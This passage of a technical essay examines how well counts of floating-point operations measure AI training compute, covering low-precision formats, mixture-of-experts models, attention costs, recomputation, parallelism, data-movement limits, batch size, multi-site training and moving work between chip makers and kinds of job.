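None of these developers used 4-bit numbers for everything. In Nemotron 3 Super, most of the large matrix multiplications used 4 bits, but the final 15 per cent of the network, the embeddings and the layers that prepare the inputs for attention used 16 bits. One type of layer used 8 bits because too many of its values would have become zero in 4 bits. NVIDIA's method also keeps the master parameters and the optimiser state in 32 bits.

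A single multiply-add can involve several number formats. For example, a Blackwell tensor core multiplies two 4-bit numbers, adjusts the result with 8-bit scales and adds it to a higher-precision total.

Suppose a training run described as "4-bit" does 85 per cent of its operations in 4 bits and 15 per cent in 16, an average of 5.8 bits per operation. On a GB200, where 4-bit operations are four times as fast as 16-bit ones, the arithmetic takes 36 per cent of the time it would take entirely in 16 bits. It would take 25 per cent if every operation used 4 bits. On a GB300, where 4-bit operations are six times as fast, the original mix takes 29 per cent.

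The developer can't simply convert the remaining 15 per cent. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4 bits for all the main layers of their 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* describes a way to keep such a run stable by using a different format for the scales, along with other changes. Which operations can use 4 bits therefore depends on the method.

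The mixture can also change during training. The developers of Dory1.0-4B used NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens of a 6-trillion-token schedule, then switched to BF16. A count based on 6ND would be the same no matter when they switched.

### Integer operations

Hooker objects that a count of floating-point operations misses integer arithmetic. This matters because integer formats can do much the same job as floating-point ones. An 8-bit integer can represent 256 evenly spaced values, and a shared scale can fit them to the range of a model's numbers. The H100 is equally fast with 8-bit integers and 8-bit floating-point numbers, so a developer who switched from floating-point numbers to integers could do the same amount of arithmetic in the same time, but a strict FLOP count would leave out most of it.

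Counts of floating-point operations exclude integer operations, which are common in inference and which researchers have also used for training. Agrusa and colleagues cite two methods for training transformers with 8-bit integers, SwitchBack and JetFire. Chip makers often avoid the problem by listing integer speeds in operations per second ("OP/s"). Counting both kinds of operation would fix the omission, but it wouldn't make them equally useful. At 4 bits, Kumar and colleagues found a clear difference in loss between integer and floating-point formats.

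### Does weighting by bits repair the count?

Bit-weighting, which counts a 16-bit operation as two 8-bit ones, fits the H100's peak speeds. It works less well for the GB300, whose bit-weighted speed is 50 per cent higher with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones.

Its other assumption, that an operation with half the bits is worth half as much, is unreliable in training. NVIDIA tested two 4-bit formats that run at the same peak speed, NVFP4 and MXFP4, the second of which has larger blocks and coarser scales. After an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, its loss was about 1.5 per cent higher with NVFP4 than in 16 bits, and about 2.5 per cent higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36 per cent more tokens, and so 36 per cent more operations at the same bit length, to reach the same loss as the NVFP4 model. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* likewise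 reports a lower loss when the 4-bit format has one exponent bit and two fraction bits instead of the usual two exponent bits and one fraction bit.

NVIDIA's test also allows a rough estimate of what a 4-bit operation is worth. If removing 1 percentage point of extra loss takes 36 per cent more tokens, removing 1.5 points takes about 59 per cent more. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives 35 per cent more compute for the same 1.5 points. Each operation in the NVFP4 run was therefore worth about 0.63 to 0.74 of a 16-bit operation. NVIDIA kept about 15 per cent of that model in 16 bits, so weighting operations by their bits would give an average of roughly 0.36, about half that estimate. The raw count gives 1, which is too high but slightly closer.

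The raw count is much more accurate for 8-bit training. By the same two methods, DeepSeek's gap of less than 0.25 per cent means that an operation in its 8-bit runs was worth at least 0.93 of a 16-bit one, whereas bit-weighting would value it at 0.5. These conversions are approximate and measure only loss, but an error large enough to justify bit-weighting for 8-bit training seems unlikely.

Bit-weighting is better suited to estimating chip time, since it gives the right answer for the example with 85 per cent 4-bit operations on a GB200. But it estimates only how long the arithmetic takes at peak speed. Dory1.0-4B trained 20 per cent faster than it would have in 16 bits, so training took 83 per cent as long, even though its developers used 4-bit numbers in every layer that supported them.

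Developers could instead report how many operations they did in each format. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) comes close by giving the share of 4-bit computation in each part of several models. But the researchers only simulated 4-bit arithmetic, by rounding the numbers to 4-bit values and multiplying them in 16 bits, because they were studying its effect on the models and not its speed. Such a report would therefore have to give both the precision of the numbers and the precision at which the chip multiplied them.

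## Costs that depend on the algorithm

Two developers who train on the same text with the same number format can still need very different numbers of operations if they design their models differently or use different methods for the same arithmetic. Their counts may also differ because they follow different rules about which operations to include.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many experts. According to *How fast can an LLM go?*, almost all developers have moved to this design since Llama 3 came out.

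Of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, 58 contain 256 experts each, plus one shared expert that every token uses. In each of these layers, a small router scores the 256 experts for each token and picks eight. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so the experts hold about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, but a single token uses only 23 billion of those. The rest of the network brings the active parameters to 37 billion per token.

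DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives two possible totals:

- active parameters: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- all parameters: 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's limit of 10^25 lies between the two totals. The first total is the correct count of the arithmetic, because a chip does no multiplications with an expert that a token skips. DeepSeek's training time confirms this. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. To do the second total, 6.0 × 10^25 operations, in that time, each chip would have had to run at about 6,200 trillion FLOP/s, three times its 8-bit peak.

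Memory requirements depend on the larger parameter count, because different tokens use different experts and the chips have to hold all of them. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 671 gigabytes, which requires at least nine H100s, although the 37 billion active parameters would fit on one. DeepSeek uses at least 32 chips to process prompts and at least 320 to generate answers.

Batching also helps less than it does with a dense model. If 100 tokens were routed to experts at random, they would use about 96 per cent of the experts in a layer. The chips would have to read nearly all the parameters, but each expert would process only about three tokens. An H100 needs about 295 tokens per expert to keep its arithmetic units busy, which requires a batch of about 9,400 tokens. DeepSeek reports that when the model generates answers, each expert usually handles no more than 256 tokens at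 a time, and that memory is the bottleneck.

Even a count based on the finished model's active parameters leaves out some training work. To improve training, DeepSeek added a module that predicts one token further ahead and can be discarded afterwards. Judging by its published dimensions, the module adds about 4 per cent to the operations per token.

### Attention and the length of the text

The 6ND rule also leaves out the cost of comparing tokens in attention, which grows with the length of the text. Suppose a model has L layers of width w and processes a sequence of s tokens. To compare one token with another, the chip multiplies two lists of w numbers and adds up the products, which takes about 2w operations. It then multiplies the other token's list of values by a weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes another 2w. The forward pass therefore needs 4w operations for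 each pair of tokens in each layer, and the backward pass needs twice as many. If every token is compared with all s tokens,

attention operations per token = 12 × L × w × s.

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384 (128 attention heads with 128 numbers each), according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). In training, its parameters account for 6N operations per token, or 2,430 billion. The table gives the attention operations per token, in billions and as a share of that parameter figure.

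| Sequence length | Comparing all tokens | Comparing earlier tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 203 (8%) | 101 (4%) |
| 32,768 | 812 (33%) | 406 (17%) |
| 131,072 | 3,247 (134%) | 1,624 (67%) |

The columns differ because of causal masking, which prevents each token from being compared with later ones. Each token therefore needs comparing with only half the sequence on average. Simple software calculates every comparison anyway and ignores the half it doesn't need, while FlashAttention can skip most of that half. Attention starts to require more floating-point operations than the parameters do at about 98,000 tokens without masking and about 196,000 with it.

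DeepSeek published both counts for the same training run in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. Each chip did 385 trillion FLOP/s (39 per cent utilisation) counting only the necessary half of the grid, and 432 trillion (44 per cent) counting all of it. At the run's reported pace, these speeds imply 250 billion and 280 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 and 4.1 × 10^24 for all of pre-training. The 6ND rule gave 3.3 × 10^24.

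Leaving out attention causes a larger error for DeepSeek-V3 than for Llama 3.1 405B because a mixture-of-experts design reduces the operations for parameters but not those for comparing tokens. At 4,096 tokens, the necessary comparisons add about 14 per cent to DeepSeek-V3's parameter operations and only 2 per cent to Llama's.

Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence, so the count depends on whether attention can cross between documents as well as on sequence length. Meta blocked attention between documents, while DeepSeek allowed it. If a sequence holds four documents of equal length, blocking attention between them removes three quarters of the comparisons.

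Because long sequences take so much compute, both developers left them until late in training. Meta used about 800 billion tokens for the stage that extended Llama's context to 131,072 tokens. Even if every sequence in that stage had been the maximum length, the comparisons between tokens would have added only about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 per cent of the model's training total.

The effect on chip time can be much larger during that stage. DeepSeek extended its model's context in two phases of about 63 billion tokens each, first with sequences of 32,000 tokens and then with sequences of 128,000. This took 119,000 GPU-hours, about five times as much chip time per token as the earlier training. Operations per token did not change under the 6ND rule, but they rose about 3.3-fold if the necessary comparisons between tokens are counted. Precision may explain some of the remaining difference,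 since DeepSeek used more bits for the attention arithmetic than for most of the rest.

Masking saves no operations when a model writes a new token at the end of a long text, because all the other tokens come before it. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast chips can generate text, counts attention over the whole context. For Llama 3.1 405B, a new token after 131,072 others takes about 1,080 billion operations for attention and 810 billion for the parameters. The usual estimate of 2N operations per token leaves out the attention operations, which are more than half of the total.

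### Doing the same work twice

When developers recompute intermediate results to save memory, the operation count depends on whether it includes the repeated operations. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) calls the count without them "model FLOPs" and the count with them "hardware FLOPs".

How much a developer recomputes depends on how much memory the chips have. *Checkmate* (2019) describes a method for choosing which results to recompute to lose the least time within a given memory limit. The same model may therefore need more operations on a chip with less memory.

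Some intermediate results take up a lot of memory but need few operations to recompute. In GPT-3, attention accounts for about 70 per cent of the memory used for intermediate results, and recomputing only its results adds 2.7 per cent to the operations. DeepSeek also recomputed selected parts of its model, including some of the matrix multiplications that prepare the inputs for attention. Judging by the model's dimensions, repeating these multiplications added at most 3 per cent to the operations.

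The 2022 paper also compares full and selective recomputation on a trillion-parameter model trained on 512 A100s. A training step took 94.4 seconds with full recomputation, and 71.5 seconds with selective recomputation and a better way of dividing the stored results between chips. Hardware utilisation, which counts the repeated operations, was about 57 per cent in both cases, while model utilisation, which leaves them out, rose from about 43 to 56 per cent.

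Both counts depend on the assumption that recomputation gives the same result as the original computation, which is no longer always true. *Know What You Need* (2026) describes a method that recomputes only part of the forward pass and accepts slightly inaccurate gradients. In tests on models with up to 488 million parameters, recomputing two thirds of the main components raised the loss by at most about 0.025. The model count is 6N with or without this shortcut, even though the resulting models differ in quality. The hardware count falls, but the method does not yet save as much time as the reduction in operations would allow.

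### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

Even a single matrix multiplication has no fixed number of operations. The usual method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with 8 multiplications and 4 additions. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7 multiplications. Suppose the top row of the first matrix is a, b and the right-hand column of the second is f, h. The top right entry of the product is then af + bh, which Strassen calculates as

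a(f − h) + (a + b)h.

This still takes two multiplications, but both products also appear in the formulas for other entries, which saves one multiplication overall.

The full method needs 18 additions and subtractions, so for single numbers it takes 25 operations instead of 12. It saves operations on large matrices, because a, b and the rest can be blocks of numbers, and multiplying two large blocks takes far more operations than adding them. Splitting a large matrix once saves almost an eighth of the operations, and applying the method again to the blocks saves almost an eighth of what remains.

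In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 49, and the usual method takes 64. This was a mathematical advance, but it needs only 2 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. Language models use real numbers, but the new method has complex numbers in its intermediate steps, and each complex multiplication takes at least three real ones.

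Memory traffic limits Strassen's method too. Suppose an H100 multiplies two 16-bit matrices with 16,384 rows and columns. The usual method takes 8.8 trillion operations, or 8.9 milliseconds at peak speed. Strassen's method, splitting the matrices once, would save 1.1 milliseconds of arithmetic. But if the chip does the 18 block additions separately, it must read and write about 7.2 gigabytes, which takes 2.2 milliseconds. Strassen's method is therefore slower here, even though it uses fewer operations. A programmer could avoid some of this traffic by combining the additions with the multiplications, but the extra additions also introduce rounding errors, which are a bigger problem with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

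### Methods that suit the chip

Strassen's method would do better on a chip with faster memory, so whether it is worth using depends on which chips people build. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker argues more generally that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had developed many of the key methods decades before GPUs made large networks practical.

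DeepSeek gave up a number format for a similar reason. The format stores the logarithms of numbers, which spreads the available values more evenly. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, an 8-bit version gave better results than the ordinary 8-bit floating-point formats. But NVIDIA's chips calculate logarithms and exponentials slowly, and their tensor cores can't multiply numbers in this format. Converting the numbers during transfers between chips could have added an overhead of 50 to 100 per cent.

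The hardware also affected how DeepSeek-V3 chooses its experts. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over eight machines and let each token use experts on at most four of them, because the links between machines are slower than the links within them. A token may therefore not be sent to an expert that the router scored highly. This limit doesn't change the number of operations, but it can change the model's output.

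Mixture-of-experts models need fewer operations than dense models of the same size, but chips perform those operations less efficiently. DeepSeek reports about 250 billion operations per training token for its model and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. Its chips each ran at 385 trillion FLOP/s, slightly slower than the 400 trillion that Meta reached, even though DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications in 8 bits, which doubles the peak speed. Utilisation was only 19 per cent of the 8-bit peak, though this figure is somewhat too low because part of the work used 16 bits. The speed was low partly because the chips have to send tokens to experts on other chips, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 cores on each chip for this communication.

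DeepSeek-V3 still took much less chip time to train, at about 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens compared with about 2 million for Llama 3.1 405B. This elevenfold difference is close to the tenfold difference in operations, so the operation count was a good guide to chip time. That was partly luck, because the gain from 8-bit arithmetic roughly offset the lower utilisation.

### What a fixed counting rule can settle

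Defenders of operation counts can reply that much of this ambiguity would disappear if everyone used the same rule. The rule could count one forward and one backward pass, treat a multiply-add as two operations, include only active parameters and count only the necessary half of attention. As *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* points out, a count of model FLOPs doesn't depend on the hardware or the software. Neither recomputation nor the choice between Strassen's method and standard matrix multiplication would affect the total. For DeepSeek-V3, an agreed treatment of attention would settle whether the total is 3.3, 3.7 or 4.1 × 10^24 operations.

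People would still have to apply the rule consistently. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that train and run language models, measures GPU utilisation with a fixed formula based on active parameters. If the number of active parameters is missing, the formula uses the total instead, which for DeepSeek-V3 would make the part of the operation count that comes from parameters 18 times too high. For TPUs, the benchmark adds up the operations that Google's compiler recorded and divides them by the time the chip spent on them, so idle time doesn't lower the result. Two utilisation figures from the same benchmark may therefore measure slightly different things.

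Even under a fixed counting rule, the number of operations doesn't predict chip time. DeepSeek's long sequences took five times as much chip time per token as its short ones, and including attention in the count would explain only part of the increase. A fixed rule also doesn't make operations in different designs equally valuable, because some designs gain more capability from each operation.

The rule would also have to distinguish a faster way of running the same model from a different model. Skipping the masked half of attention doesn't change the output, so it makes sense to use the same count whether or not the software skips it. Some newer designs, known as sparse attention, also skip comparisons with earlier tokens, which can change the output. Counting those skipped comparisons would overstate the computation the new design uses, but leaving them out would mean that two models with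 the same number of parameters and training tokens have different totals.

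## Moving work between chips, sites and kinds of job

Under an agreed counting rule, a training run has the same number of operations wherever it takes place, but a stock of chips with enough FLOP/s may still be unable to do it. A developer who moves work to other chips may have to send more data between them, rewrite software or accept a worse model.

### Splitting a run between chips

No single H100 could have trained Llama 3.1 405B, so Meta divided the work among thousands of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to do this.

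In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different part of the training batch. Before each parameter update, the copies have to average their gradients. Each copy adds up one share of the gradients for all the others, then collects the finished shares from them. With n copies, each receives 2(n − 1)/n numbers per parameter, or about two when n is large. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes per number, each copy receives about 1.6 trillion bytes per update.

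Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to different chips. It needs little communication, because each chip passes on only one list of numbers per token, which takes up 33 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B. But the later chips have nothing to do until the earlier ones finish. Developers therefore cut the batch into m smaller pieces and send them through one after another. With p stages, each chip is idle for this share of the time:

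(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m).

With 8 stages and 8 pieces, the chips are idle 47 per cent of the time, and with 32 pieces, 18 per cent. Newer schedules can remove nearly all of this idle time by putting off calculating the gradients of the parameters, which no other stage needs immediately, until a chip would otherwise be idle.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer across chips. The chips have to combine their partial results after every one or two matrix multiplications, so developers use it only where the links between chips are very fast. Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips, which exchange tokens in every layer that has experts.

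Developers usually combine these methods. The traffic from each method grows with the number of parts it creates, but the number of chips is the product of those numbers, so a combination can use many chips with few parts per method. The developers of Falcon-180B used 4,096 chips to train 64 copies of the model, each split into 8 pipeline stages with 8 slices per layer.

The links between chips therefore matter as much as the chips. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the A100's link speed as 600 gigabytes per second over NVIDIA's own connections and 64 over the standard one. Eight A100s have the same total FLOP/s with either connection, but only the faster one suits tensor parallelism. Even identical chips in the same building are not fully interchangeable. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, assigning a job to randomly chosen machines in a 512-GPU cluster can make the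 job run two to three times slower, because too much traffic crosses the same parts of the network.

### How much of the peak developers reach

Published utilisation figures have not risen with newer chips. The 2022 study of recomputation reported 56 per cent model utilisation on 512 A100s, and Meta reported 41 per cent on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for pre-training on NVIDIA's B300 chips, or 18 per cent after allowing for restarts. The chips are not the only difference, because Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that usually lowers utilisation.

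A newer chip can do more useful work per second than an older one even if it reaches a lower percentage of its peak speed. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s for each chip in a 72-chip NVIDIA rack. If the B300's peak is similar, and Reflection AI measured utilisation against it, each of its chips did about 525 trillion useful operations per second, compared with 400 trillion for each of Meta's H100s. The B300 would then have about 2.5 times the H100's peak speed but only 1.3 times its achieved speed.

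Such comparisons depend on which peak the developer used. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measures utilisation in 4-bit training against the 16-bit peak, so the figure can exceed 100 per cent. Its 8-billion-parameter test model needs about 58 billion operations per training token. A chip that processed 50,000 tokens per second would do 2,900 trillion operations per second, which is 116 per cent utilisation by this measure.

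Repeated work causes a similar problem. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a model for generating images and videos, trained on 256 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. The reported utilisation rose from 26 to 33 per cent when engineers corrected the formula to include recomputation, which brought it close to the 34 per cent from the chips' own counters. The chips ran no faster after the correction, which only changed the measure from model utilisation to hardware utilisation.

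Operators can't avoid these choices by checking whether their chips are busy. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that ordinary GPU usage can stay high while model utilisation falls, because a chip waiting for memory may still appear to be in use.

### How large a run can get in three months

If chips were perfectly interchangeable, a developer could always finish a larger training run on time by adding more of them. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a run could get before adding chips would no longer be enough. They simulated three-month runs, searched for the best way to split each one across chips, and looked for the point where utilisation fell below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain.

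For dense models on H100s, the threshold was about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 500 times the training total of Llama 3.1 405B. At the speed Meta reached per chip, a run that large would need about 6 million H100s to finish in three months. Data movement inside a well-built cluster therefore shouldn't prevent developers from using many more chips than Meta did.

The A100's threshold was slightly higher, at 3 × 10^28, although it is the slower chip. Arithmetic speed increased more from the A100 to the H100 than link and memory bandwidth did, so data movement became a bottleneck sooner on the H100. For mixture-of-experts models, the thresholds were 7 × 10^28 on H100s and 2 × 10^29 on A100s.

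Above the threshold, a developer can still train larger models by accepting lower utilisation. There is also a hard limit, which comes from delays that extra chips can't remove. Epoch AI gives an example with a 120-layer model and 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and the communication that follows. Each layer has two multiplications, and each update requires a forward and a backward pass, so an update takes at least

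4 × 120 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 milliseconds.

In three months, a model can go through about 1.8 billion updates of 4 million tokens each, or about 7 × 10^15 tokens in total. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with nearly 400 trillion parameters, which would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Adding more chips would not allow a larger run within the three months unless the developer changed the training method.

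These estimates are optimistic in some ways. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that chips never fail, that developers don't need recomputation and that tokens spread evenly among experts. Their simplified model also leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention. Cost might be the first limit in any case, since they calculate that 10^30 operations would cost more than a trillion dollars at the H100 rental prices of September 2024.

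Better hardware would raise the threshold, but it would have to improve in several ways at once. For dense models, cutting all delays to a tenth would raise it from 2 × 10^28 to 10^29 FLOP. Connecting every H100 at the speed of NVIDIA's links within a machine would raise it to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, and doing both would raise it to 5 × 10^31 FLOP.

Batch size, the number of tokens in each update, matters even more. The hard limit on training compute grows with the square of the batch size, because larger batches allow more parameters and more training tokens in the same time. In the main simulations, batch size grows slowly as models get larger. Epoch AI puts the threshold at 3 × 10^30 FLOP under a faster growth rate from another 2024 study, and at 3 × 10^33 under the rate that DeepSeek reported. The original figure of 2 × 10^28 therefore depends as much on assumptions about training methods as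 on the capabilities of H100s.

### When a larger batch stops helping

An update can use more chips if its batch contains more tokens. The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the model, and a larger batch makes it less noisy. Starting at roughly the critical batch size, the estimate is good enough that adding tokens barely improves the update.

An approximate formula from a 2018 OpenAI study shows the effect:

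progress per update = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size).

The noise scale is the batch size at which an update makes half the maximum progress. If a developer doubles a batch that is a tenth of that size, progress per update rises by 83 per cent, so twice as many chips finish training in little more than half the time. If the batch already equals the noise scale, doubling it raises progress per update by only a third. Twice as many chips then cut the time by only a quarter, and the developer needs 50 per cent more operations to reach the same loss. The run with the larger batch therefore has a higher operation count, although the model is no better.

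In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly. They took saved copies of two partly trained OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained each for another 2 billion tokens with different batch sizes. They then looked for the largest batch size that did not raise the loss by more than 0.01.

The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. It was similar for both models. The usual estimate from gradient noise was several orders of magnitude too low, so cautious assumptions based on that theory look less secure. When the researchers increased the batch size during training, the smaller model reached a slightly lower loss than in its original run, with 43 per cent fewer updates.

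A smaller experiment is consistent with this. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that, over 10.4 billion training tokens, the best loss varied by at most 0.004 across batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens.

The critical batch size also depends on the optimiser. The common choice, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon and SOAP treat each matrix of parameters as a whole. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) compared the three optimisers in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, on models with up to 72 billion parameters. AdamW did worse as batches grew, but Muon and SOAP still trained stably with up to 100 million tokens per update. In the simple calculation of the three-month limit, raising the batch from 4 million to 100 million tokens would allow a run 625 times as large.

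Relying on that figure would be risky, because Khona and colleagues only tested runs of up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a seven-hundredth of Llama 3.1 405B's total. A larger batch also lowered the MMLU-Pro score of a 30-billion-parameter model trained with Muon, from 58.2 per cent at a batch size of 25 million tokens to 55.6 per cent at three times that size. With AdamW, the model scored 54.5 per cent at the smaller batch size.

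Mixture-of-experts models may tolerate large batches better, because each expert in a model like DeepSeek-V3 processes only about 3 per cent of the batch. But the parts of the model that every token uses still process the whole batch, so they are more likely to limit batch size.

### Training across several sites

Developers may want to combine chips at several sites because no single site has enough power. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* describes spreading data centres across several power networks as one way to keep increasing training compute.

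With ordinary data parallelism, the sites have to exchange gradients at every update. If Meta had split Llama 3.1 405B's training equally between two sites, with a copy of the model at each, each site would have had to receive 810 gigabytes per update. That would take 65 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, while the 16,384 chips Meta used took about 6 seconds for an update of 16 million tokens. If the chips waited for the data, they would be idle more than 90 per cent of the time.

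A fast enough network solves this problem without changing the training method. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023 and still synchronised the copies of the model at every update.

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, also from 2023, works over much slower links. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of updates, then calculates the change in its parameters. The sites average these changes, and a second optimiser applies the average to a shared model, from which every site continues. In the two-site example, an exchange after every 500 updates would add 65 seconds to 49 minutes of training, an overhead of about 2 per cent.

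In DeepMind's tests, eight groups of chips trained models as good as those from ordinary training while communicating 500 times less often, but the models had at most 400 million parameters. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, reduces peak demand on the network by sending different parts of the model at different times while training continues.

Prime Intellect, a company that organises training over the internet, used a form of DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Training covered 1 trillion tokens and used up to 14 machines at once on three continents. Prime Intellect reports that communication fell 400-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism. The machines spent 83 per cent of their time on training when they were spread across continents, and 96 per cent when they were all in the United States.

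By the 6ND rule, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in 2026 as the largest run of this kind, has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the same rule, it took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, or about an eightieth of Llama 3.1 405B's total. These projects show that scattered chips can train a useful model, but they don't show that scattered chips can replace a leading developer's cluster.

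DiLoCo also needs enough memory at each site for a full copy of the model. INTELLECT-1's contributors provided machines with eight H100s each, and a thousand home computers with the same total FLOP/s could not have replaced them. The copies diverge between exchanges, so the calculation differs from that of an ordinary run, and the two may produce models of different quality even with equal operation counts.

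### Moving between NVIDIA, Google and Amazon chips

Moving work to another make of chip requires different software. Programs for NVIDIA's GPUs usually rely on its CUDA tools, Google's TPUs use a compiler called XLA, and Amazon's Trainium chips use Amazon's Neuron software. General-purpose libraries hide many of the differences, but the fastest programs are written for one chip design. FlashAttention-4, for example, works around slow units on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A developer who moves a model may have to rewrite such programs, divide the model among chips differently and check that its answers are still right.

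*A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier* (2024) discusses one such move, to a US government supercomputer with AMD chips. Making an existing training program, Megatron-DeepSpeed, work well on the new machine was a research project in itself. The researchers adapted the program and ran some data through a trillion-parameter model to find what limited the program's speed. They did not intend to finish training the model.

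Anthropic's experience is the best evidence that a developer can make different chips interchangeable. It serves its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, and requires equivalent answer quality on all three. In September 2025 it published an account of three faults that had recently made Claude's answers worse. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, and the other two were specific to TPUs.

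The simpler TPU fault was a configuration error. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might get a few Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The other fault came from mixing levels of numerical precision on TPUs. Claude's software calculated next-token probabilities in 16 bits, but the TPU compiler converted some steps to 32 bits because this was faster on the chip. Different steps could then give different tokens the highest probability, and the program sometimes dropped the most likely one. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. When its engineers rewrote the code in August 2025, they removed the workaround and exposed a deeper error in an operation that quickly finds the most likely tokens. The operation gave wrong results only with certain batch sizes and settings, and the error could disappear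 when engineers turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic switched to an exact version of the operation and accepted a small loss of speed. Greater precision had helped cause the problem, so a specification sheet wouldn't have revealed it. The case doesn't show that TPUs are less reliable than GPUs, since any of the three platforms could have faults of its own.

Moving between chip makers therefore takes mostly one-time work. Once Anthropic has a tested version of Claude for each platform, it can send a request to whichever chips are free. For a university group with a few thousand GPU-hours, adapting its code would probably take up much of its time, so equally fast TPUs would be worth less to it.

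### Moving between training, inference and reinforcement learning

Generating answers depends more on memory bandwidth than pre-training does, so a developer with both H100s and H200s would gain more by using the H200s for inference.

Training also takes more memory than running a model. With AdamW, a developer typically stores about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a master copy and 8 for two running averages. Llama 3.1 405B therefore needs about 6.5 trillion bytes for training, which takes at least 81 H100s, while 11 can hold the finished model at 16 bits. A company could own enough chips to run the model but too few to train it, however long it was willing to wait.

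Some chips are designed for only part of a job. In September 2025 NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX, a chip for processing long prompts, which would work alongside other Rubin chips that generate the answers. A data centre built with this split would be harder to switch to pre-training than one full of ordinary GPUs.

Reinforcement learning involves both generating answers and updating the model. Reflection AI used 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks to generate more than 100 million attempts at tasks and train the model Beam on them. The process was asynchronous, so the chips generating answers and the chips doing the training did not have to wait for each other at every update.

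If all those chips ran throughout, they used about 7 million GPU-hours. Pre-training took much less chip time. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At 18 per cent of a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, that takes about 2 million GPU-hours. Both stages used chips of the same generation, which suggests a developer can use one type of GPU for very different work. But an outsider who estimated total chip time from pre-training alone would miss most of it.

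There is less public evidence of laboratories moving the same chips between jobs. The clearest example is from early 2025, when DeepSeek described how it served its models on H800s, the type of chip it had also used to train V3. It ran inference on all its available machines when demand was high and moved some to research and training at night. Over one day, inference used an average of about 227 machines, with eight chips each, and a peak of 278. The difference would free about 410 chips on average, or about a fifth of the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train V3.

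Those chips are most useful for experiments that fit into a few hours. To add them to a large training run every night, DeepSeek would have to divide the model or the batch differently, then reverse the change in the morning.

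## How well training totals predict capability

An operation count is a poor guide to the chips and hours a job will take, but people mostly use training totals to judge how capable a model is. The scaling laws support this use for models that share a design and learn from similar data. However, two models from different companies or years can have the same total and very different abilities.

### Training compute and test scores

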